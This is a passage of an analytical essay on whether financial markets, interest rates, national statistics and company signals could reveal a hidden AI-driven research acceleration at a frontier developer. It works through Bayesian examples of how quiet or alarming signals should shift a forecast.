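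Anthropic's employees know the most about its research, but US law forbids them to trade on important information that the company has not made public, or to pass it to someone who will. Insiders had much less to fear in 1954, because the SEC first punished someone for this kind of trading on a stock exchange in 1961. The law may now also cover an employee who buys shares in a supplier, since a federal jury in 2024 found a drug-company employee liable for using his employer's secret to bet on a different drug company. Some people break the law anyway, but they have good reason to keep their trades small.

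If employees obey the law, Anthropic's price can reflect an acceleration only after the company discloses it or someone leaks it. The price would then move within minutes, but an outsider could learn more by reading the disclosure.

Anthropic's share price might not even rise during an intelligence explosion. A share price reflects what shareholders expect to earn, and an explosion could make the company's research much faster but its profits less certain, because it might produce a model too dangerous to sell or lead the government to restrict the company. The November reports gave investors reasons for both hope and fear, since the models were apparently very capable and staff doubted that anyone could release them safely.

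### Why expected upheaval should raise interest rates

Interest rates may avoid this ambiguity. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. In both cases, people have less reason to save, because they expect to be so much richer that their savings would matter little, or to die before they can spend them. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

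The standard equation for this is

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption and $\sigma$ measures how strongly people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. The remaining term, $\rho$, is how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it.

If $\sigma = 1$, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. Suppose a household consumes $100 this year and expects to consume $102 next year. An extra dollar next year is worth about 2 percent less to it than a dollar now, and a further 1 percent less because it is impatient, so it will lend only at an interest rate of about 3 percent or more. If it expects to consume $130 next year, it will lend only at about 31 percent or more. Chow and colleagues use the same figures, including 30 percent growth because economists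 often define explosive growth that way. In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates in their data had never exceeded 5 percent. A 2 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise $\rho$ and add roughly 2 percentage points to the rate.

Bonds of different lengths could also indicate when investors expect the change. Suppose growth will be 2 percent for the next 20 years and there is some chance that it will then jump to 30 percent. With the same values as before, the equation's logic gives these rates:

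| Chance of explosive growth after 20 years | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 12.3% |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth barely raises the 30-year interest rate. If the explosion happens, people will be about 20 times richer after a decade of it, and a bond payment will be worth almost nothing to them. Buyers therefore value the bond almost entirely for what it is worth to them if growth stays ordinary, which still has a 90 percent chance. Low rates are strong evidence that investors do not consider an explosion nearly certain, but they are compatible with a chance that most people would find alarming.

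Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. The periods overlap heavily, so there are fewer independent observations than it seems. For the link between rates and the risk of death, the essay cites studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

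The US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Basil Halperin put it at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He concluded that investors were not predicting growth of 30 percent, or even 10 percent, with any confidence over the next decade or so. He thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5 percent growth, which would itself be astonishing.

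### What bond yields did when new models came out

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi studied how they changed around the dates of 30 AI releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If investors take the possibility of an AI-driven transformation seriously, a new model should change what they will pay for a long-term government bond, even though the bond has no direct connection to AI.

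Yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. To check whether this was chance, the economists compared the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that the result was significant over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.04) but not over 30 (p = 0.13).

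They then sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell by a large and statistically significant amount only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI, but Chow and colleagues predict that good news about AI progress would raise yields.

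A simple version of the savings equation implies that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the declines would total about 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of yearly probability. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, so they discuss other explanations.

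One explanation of how AI could lower interest rates comes from a 2026 paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares, those who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy grows. They save more, and the safe interest rate falls. In the paper's main scenario, it drops to nearly zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Another possibility is that AI enriches people who already save most of their income, which increases demand for safe bonds. A third is that faster growth would make the US government less likely to default. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the third, because the price of insurance against an American default showed no consistent movement around the AI model releases.

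An earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), predicts the opposite. It assumes that a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the automated labour it controls, so households compete to accumulate wealth, and interest rates rise substantially before the technology exists. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models and rose around the release of open-weight ones. A change in rates is therefore weak evidence for a forecaster who doesn't know which direction to expect.

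Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release. Outside testers had early access to at least some of the models, so some traders may have heard about them in advance, as somebody apparently did with lithium. Even so, the warning came only two or three weeks ahead, and it concerned models that were about to go on sale.

### What could keep an explosion out of bond prices

Chow and colleagues rely on the idea that financial markets gather scattered information well, because anyone who knows better than the current price can make money by correcting it. In their essay, they estimated that investors who were wrong about AI were leaving about $1 trillion unclaimed in US government bonds alone. But few people would know about a secret acceleration at one developer, and the market for US government bonds is worth tens of trillions of dollars. Although a few buyers could move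 Lithium Corp.'s share price, a few hundred AI researchers who bet their savings against Treasury bonds would not noticeably change the yield.

A correct bet could also lose money for years, because its profit depends on what other investors believe and when. Suppose a trader borrows and sells 30-year bonds that make a single payment at the end, correctly believing that the real yield should be 5.75 percent instead of 2.75. If other investors soon agree, the bonds lose about 58 percent of their value and the trader makes a large profit. If the yield first falls by one percentage point, the bonds gain 34 percent, and the lender may demand more collateral than the trader can provide.

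The bet could also pay off too late. If nobody else is persuaded until the explosion arrives, money will have lost most of its value to the trader by then, because he will be either dead or surrounded by abundance. To enjoy the winnings, he needs a period in which investors have accepted the forecast and ordinary life continues, which a fast takeoff might not include.

Growth may also fail to raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues themselves discuss a case in which growth consists largely of new products. If AI brings medicines and pleasures that nobody can buy today, people may still value an extra dollar in the future highly, however rich they expect to be, and so keep saving. Even then, expected extinction would raise rates.

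Interest rates also move for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion. Halperin attributes much of the rise since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation, and some of it to companies borrowing to build data centres. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. They calculate that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Such borrowing would raise rates whether or not the data centres pay off. A Reuters columnist thought long-term bonds might finally be responding to AI spending, but also pointed to inflation from higher oil prices. Officials at the US central bank disagree even about ordinary influences on rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite one governor,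 Stephen Miran, who argued that tariffs and other fiscal measures were pushing the underlying rate strongly down.

### Nordhaus's tests and the Takeoff Tracker

National statistics don't depend on what investors believe. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, by which he meant a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise ever faster. He proposed six tests:

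- Companies can readily replace workers with capital, such as machines and software.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Owners of capital receive a rising share of national income.
- The amount of capital per unit of output is rising, perhaps at an increasing rate.
- Computers and software make up a rising share of all capital.
- More of the growth in productivity is escaping the official accounts.

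Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* now runs a version of his tests every month. It keeps the tests on productivity, capital's share of income and computing's share of capital. It omits the first and last tests because the data are poor, and the test on capital per unit of output because that ratio might fall in an economy that runs on AI, as each machine produces more and more. It adds measures of output, interest rates and energy, for a total of 12 indicators.

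To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates how far the indicator would normally deviate from it. It centres the simulations on the trend's 2010 level. The current value, averaged over a year, counts as mild evidence of takeoff if it is higher than at least 80 percent of the simulated values, and as strong evidence if it is higher than at least 95 percent. A value in the bottom 20 percent counts as evidence against takeoff, and values in between are neutral. The readings in June 2026 were as follows.

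| Indicator | Evidence of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of productivity, all inputs | Neutral |
| Growth of output per hour worked | Neutral |
| 10-year real interest rate | Neutral |
| Capital's share of national income | Strong |
| Capital's share of the price of electronics, including suppliers | Neutral |
| The same share in the industry where it is highest | Neutral |
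| Computing and related equipment, as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software, as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research, as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

The capital share of a product's price is the part that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines without paid labour. In electronics, where one would most expect to see this, the share was flat or falling slightly.

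Five of the 12 indicators were above neutral, but two or three would reach that level by chance in an ordinary economy. Both strong readings continue old trends. The lab compares today's values with those of 2010, so an indicator that has simply kept rising for 16 years can earn a strong grade. The lab chose this deliberately because it regards a persistent trend as evidence too. But both trends began well before ChatGPT, and growth and productivity, which an explosion would have to change, were neutral. The lab itself sees no decisive evidence of takeoff.

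These indicators would show an acceleration only after it had spread through the economy, and would miss one still confined to a single company. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.2 percent of American output. If that revenue had doubled in the next quarter without reducing customers' other spending, total output would have risen by 0.2 percent, which is within the range of ordinary revisions to the figures.

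A developer that used its best models only for its own research would add even less to measured output. It would buy electricity and computers, but the statistics combine its purchases with everyone else's. Chip rents and memory prices also reflect the combined demand of all buyers. Nor could an observer identify the developer from bond yields, since a lender who expects explosive growth will demand the same interest whichever company causes it.

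## How much each signal should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a frontier developer is accelerating now, meaning that its AI systems are speeding up its research well beyond the earlier trend. Each public signal should move the odds by its likelihood ratio. The numerator of that ratio, the probability of the signal if the developer is accelerating, depends heavily on whether the developer sells its best model.

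| Signal | If the developer sells its best model | If it withholds the model | Main innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between developers' benchmark scores | Widens after about six months | No change, or the developer seems to fall behind | A new method, or a rival's late release |
| Pace of the best public scores | Rises above trend | No change | An advance by human researchers |
| API prices | Could fall or rise | Little change, or a rise if chips are short | A price war |
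| Profit margins | Gross margin probably rises | Gross margin may rise while operating margin falls | Chip costs, discounts, fast growth |
| Switching | Many kinds of customers arrive and stay | No change, or customers leave | One good product |
| Chips moved to research | Little change if it can rent more | Tighter usage limits, fewer tokens sold | Demand outgrowing supply |
| Developer's share price | Probably rises | No change until a disclosure or leak | Public news, purchases by index funds |
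| Long-term real interest rates | Rise if investors expect much faster growth | No change | Inflation, heavy borrowing |
| National statistics | Growth rises, but late | No change | Trends that began before ChatGPT |
| Disclosures and staff reports | Describe much faster research | The same, if anyone talks | Promotion, legal caution |

If the developer withholds its model, most of these signals change little. Those in the rows on chips and disclosures are the most likely to change, because the developer still needs chips to run its AI researchers and its staff still know what is going on.

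### Weights for quiet and alarming readings

An alarming reading and a quiet reading of the same signal can move a forecast by very different amounts. Nobody has measured these amounts, so the ranges below are judgements based on how each signal behaved in 2025 and 2026. They rest on the assumption that a developer whose progress is accelerating would be more likely to withhold its best model than to sell it.

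Lead times depend on how long the run-up lasts, which nobody knows. The table assumes that the outcome comes two years after the acceleration begins and that the developer sells its models as usual.

| Signal | Alarming reading | Lead time | Judged ratio, quiet | Judged ratio, alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gap | More than 10 ECI points, widening for six months | 3 months | 0.75–0.95 | 5–15 |
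| Pace of the best scores | A record above Epoch AI's prediction interval | 13 months | 0.75–0.9 | 2–4 |
| API prices | A deep cut to the best model that no rival matches for six months | Up to 18 months | 0.95–1 | 2–4 |
| Profit margins | A jump in gross margin while prices stay flat | Up to 20 months | 0.95–1 | 1.5–3 |
| Switching | Many kinds of customers pay more and stay through several rival releases | About 6 months | 0.85–1 | 3–8 |
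| Chips moved to research | Higher prices and tighter limits while token sales fall | Up to 23 months | 0.85–1 | 3–8 |
| Share price | A large rise that no public news explains | Unknown | About 1 | 1–1.5 |
| Real interest rates | A jump that inflation and borrowing don't explain | Unknown | About 1 | 1–1.5 |
| National statistics | Productivity growth far above trend | Probably none | About 1 | 1–2 |
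| Disclosures and staff reports | The developer or many of its staff say AI is driving much faster research | Up to 22 months | 0.8–1 | 2–5 |

With a shorter run-up, several of these warnings would come too late to be useful. If the run-up lasted one year, a record above the prediction interval would come about a month before the outcome, and the benchmark gap and customer switching would become convincing only after it.

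The thresholds for an alarming reading are deliberately hard to meet. An 80 percent price cut, a quarterly fall in operating margin and a 56 percent rally in a newly listed share all happened in 2026 for ordinary reasons, so each should get a ratio of about one. Even a break in the pace of progress should get no more than 4, because human researchers caused one in 2024 with reasoning models.

The rows on chips and disclosures are the most useful for early warning, but both depend on what the developer chooses to publish. Toner and colleagues instead distinguish tests of ability from signs of actual use inside companies. Tests can lead because a system can do a task before anyone relies on it for that task, while they class signs of use as trailing. For an outsider the order may reverse, because a company can report how it uses a model months before anyone else can test it.

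### Four quiet signals

Suppose the forecaster starts with a 10 percent chance that one developer is accelerating, which is odds of 1 to 9. Let near-parity in benchmark scores have a probability of 0.7 if one developer is accelerating and 0.9 if none is. Parity then changes the odds to

$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.7}{0.9}\approx 0.086$$

which is a probability of about 8 percent. Now suppose prices, margins and customers' choices are quiet too, and give each the same two probabilities. (This is generous, since the judged ratios for all three are closer to one.) If the four signals are independent, the forecaster multiplies by the same ratio four times:

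$$\frac{1}{9}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^4\approx 0.041$$

The forecast falls to about 4 percent. But the signals aren't independent, because a single decision to withhold the best model would prevent all four from appearing.

To include that decision, suppose an accelerating developer withholds its model with a probability of 70 percent, and that each signal then stays quiet with its normal probability of 0.9. For each signal's overall probability to remain 0.7, its probability of staying quiet when the developer does sell the model, $q$, must satisfy

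$$0.7\times 0.9+0.3\,q=0.7, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx 0.23$$

A developer that was accelerating and selling its best model would therefore disturb any given signal about three times in four. The probability that all four stay quiet is

$$0.7\times 0.9^4+0.3\times 0.23^4\approx 0.460$$

if one developer is accelerating, and $0.9^4\approx 0.656$ if none is. The ratio is 0.460 ÷ 0.656, or about 0.70, and the forecast falls from 10 percent only to about 7.

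| Quiet signals | Forecast if independent | Forecast with a 70% chance of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 7.2% |

After the second signal, the others add almost nothing. If $w$ is the chance of withholding, $n$ the normal probability that a signal is quiet, and $k$ the number of quiet signals, the combined ratio is

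$$w+(1-w)\left(\frac{q}{n}\right)^k$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as quiet signals accumulate, but it can't become negative, so the ratio can't fall below $w$. Of the original 10 percent, three points are the probability that a developer is accelerating and selling its best model, and seven are the probability that it is accelerating and withholding that model. Quiet markets eliminate nearly all of the three points but none of the seven.

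The chance of withholding therefore matters more than the number of signals. If that chance were 20 percent, with the same $q$, four quiet signals would cut the forecast to about 2 percent. The 70 percent figure is a guess, and Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 supports a lower one, since it put a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview on sale after fifteen weeks. But a developer gains most from withholding when it is far ahead, and by November staff at two companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

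The floor also depends on the assumption that a hidden acceleration affects none of the signals. If a developer diverted chips from its customers, their usage limits would tighten. Steady limits would then be evidence against a hidden acceleration too, and could push the ratio below 0.70.

### One alarming signal, and then a second

An alarming signal can move a forecast much further than its absence can. Suppose the signal has a 0.3 probability of appearing if a developer is accelerating and a 0.05 probability if none is. The ratio is 6, so if the signal appears, the odds go from 1:9 to 6:9 and the forecast rises from 10 to 40 percent. If it doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74, and the forecast falls to 7.6 percent. The signal has the larger effect because it is rare when no developer is accelerating, while its absence is common in either case.

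Two such alarms would raise the forecast to 80 percent if they were independent. But one ordinary cause can set off both, just as withholding can keep several signals quiet at once. For example, a new method from human researchers could give one developer higher scores, more customers and better margins within months. Suppose that such an advance sets off both alarms in 4 percent of ordinary periods, and that otherwise each goes off about 1 percent of the time. Each alarm still goes off in about 5 percent of ordinary periods, but both go off together in about 4 percent, rather than the 0.25 percent expected if they were independent. If a hidden acceleration again looks like an ordinary period, the ratio for the pair is about 6.5, and the second alarm raises the forecast only from 40 to 42 percent.

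A third kind of dependence involves investment. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most on AI infrastructure often make the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm what they predict. Companies may also spend because they fear what would happen if a competitor got there first. The RAND report still rates capital investment as a highly robust signal, which looks too high because the ratings in that table are supposed to reflect independence. A forecaster who has already updated on a developer's warning about faster research should give little extra weight to the same developer's chip orders.

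### Where to start

The 10 percent in these examples is arbitrary, and published forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions, how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among the specialists and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

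More exactly, the event was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute accounts for both larger training runs and better algorithms by measuring how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model with older methods. Since the two years must end before 2029, growth at a steady pace of three times the 2018–2024 average would have to begin by about January 2027. A later start would require a faster pace.

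That makes the date fairly close to what a forecaster in late 2026 wants to know, but the event is different. It would include a speed-up shared by every developer, or one caused by human ideas or more chips, although both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. It would exclude a case where AI systems only doubled a developer's pace.

Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gave a much higher probability for a different event. In *Import AI 455*, he put the chance at 60 percent or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also gives a figure of 30 percent by 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the event as an AI model "fully training its successor", which is slightly stronger than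 Clark's wording, since a company might have a system capable of this and still keep people involved.

Clark reasons from many public tests. Between late 2023 and spring 2026, the best score on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from about 2 percent to 93.9 percent. The best score on a test of reproducing published research rose from 21.5 percent to 95.5 percent in about 15 months. Clark concedes that each test is flawed and relies on their combined trend. Averaging removes flaws that differ from test to test, but most of these tests share the flaw of covering only work that software can score. Choosing a research direction is much harder to score. Clark also doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks it may not need to, because most AI research is patient engineering.

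Clark's 60 percent is the probability that an AI system will be able to build its successor, which it might do no faster than people would. The research organisation Forethought estimates a probability of about 60 percent that, once AI research is fully automated, software progress will keep accelerating for at least a while after an initial speed-up. Multiplying the two estimates gives a 36 percent chance of both, though the acceleration might begin after 2028. This figure is rough because the estimates come from different people, who may define automation differently. Forethought also expects the initial speed-up alone to make software progress about eight times faster than in 2020–2024, so a threefold speed-up could happen even without further acceleration.

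In October 2026 the same co-founder told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting that "the singularity is here". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, uses "singularity" to mean a general speeding-up of science and gives no new probability, so the speech doesn't provide a starting point for a forecast. The speaker does have inside knowledge, but also a stake in the company.

The table below applies the two ratios from the examples to different starting points. The last row uses Clark's number unchanged, as a careless forecaster might.

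| Starting probability | After four quiet signals (ratio 0.70) | After one alarming signal (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6% | 34% |
| 20% | 15% | 60% |
| 60% | 51% | 90% |

Someone who starts at 8 percent and sees an alarm ends up with a lower forecast than someone who starts at 60 percent and sees four quiet signals. With ratios this weak, the starting forecast affects the result more than the market signals do.

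One reason to raise the survey's figures is that panels of this kind have tended to underestimate AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five problems. In an earlier forecasting experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress more than machine-learning researchers did. One reason to lower the figures is that Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself in 2026, although they think it is strengthening.

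The forecaster also has to avoid counting evidence twice. The people METR surveyed in the summer of 2025 could already see that the leading developers were close together, so anyone who starts from their numbers should update only on what has happened since the survey.

### Evidence that both sides can explain away

Toner and colleagues, in their workshop report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warn that new evidence may not settle the dispute over an intelligence explosion, because each side has assumptions that let it explain away contrary results. In mid-2025, for instance, models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software around the models and predicted a rapid catch-up once someone improved it. The two sides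 also disagree about what a growing share of automated research tasks implies. One side expects the time saved to speed up the automation of the rest, while the other thinks AI has taken the easy tasks and will soon run out of them.

Forecasters disagree about likelihood ratios as well as starting probabilities. In METR's survey, respondents gave new forecasts assuming that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The specialists' median rose only from 20 to 20.5 percent, a ratio of about 1.03. Both groups were very small, so these ratios are rough.

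Forecasters can also change their minds without new evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the project behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that improvements to its model shifted the median date for fully automated coding by three to five years, more than new observations did.

In the survey, the gap between the two groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, even though they gave the evidence different weights. METR concludes that this one observation would resolve most of their disagreement about acceleration. Seeing AI master day-long research tasks would not help, because many forecasters already expected that by 2027. Even supposing a tenfold acceleration, the two groups still disagreed strongly about the chance of extreme effects on society.

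Combinations of signals can also distinguish between explanations that no signal can distinguish alone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that no single metric tracks automated research perfectly, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, if a company relied on AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work, the combination would be more worrying than either change alone.

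The same reasoning applies to the rise in prices and fall in token sales that would follow if a developer moved chips from customers to research. Each is common alone, but the two rarely happen together. With invented probabilities for one quarter:

| Event | If one developer is accelerating | If none is | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its prices rise | 24% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Its token sales fall | 24% | 20% | 1.2 |
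| Both | 16% | 2% | 8 |

A forecaster who treated the two events as independent would multiply their likelihood ratios, 1.2 and 1.2, and move from 10 percent to 14 percent. The correct ratio for the pair is 8, which gives 47 percent. The two events could also appear together when the developer withholds its best model, which is when benchmark scores and switching are least useful.

The forecaster has to choose the combination of signals in advance. Ten signals make 45 pairs, and if each pair had a 2 percent chance of an odd coincidence in an ordinary quarter, about one would turn up every quarter. Someone would also have to publish the token sales, and both sides of the dispute would have to agree beforehand on roughly how likely the combination is under each explanation, because otherwise the losing side could explain the result away.
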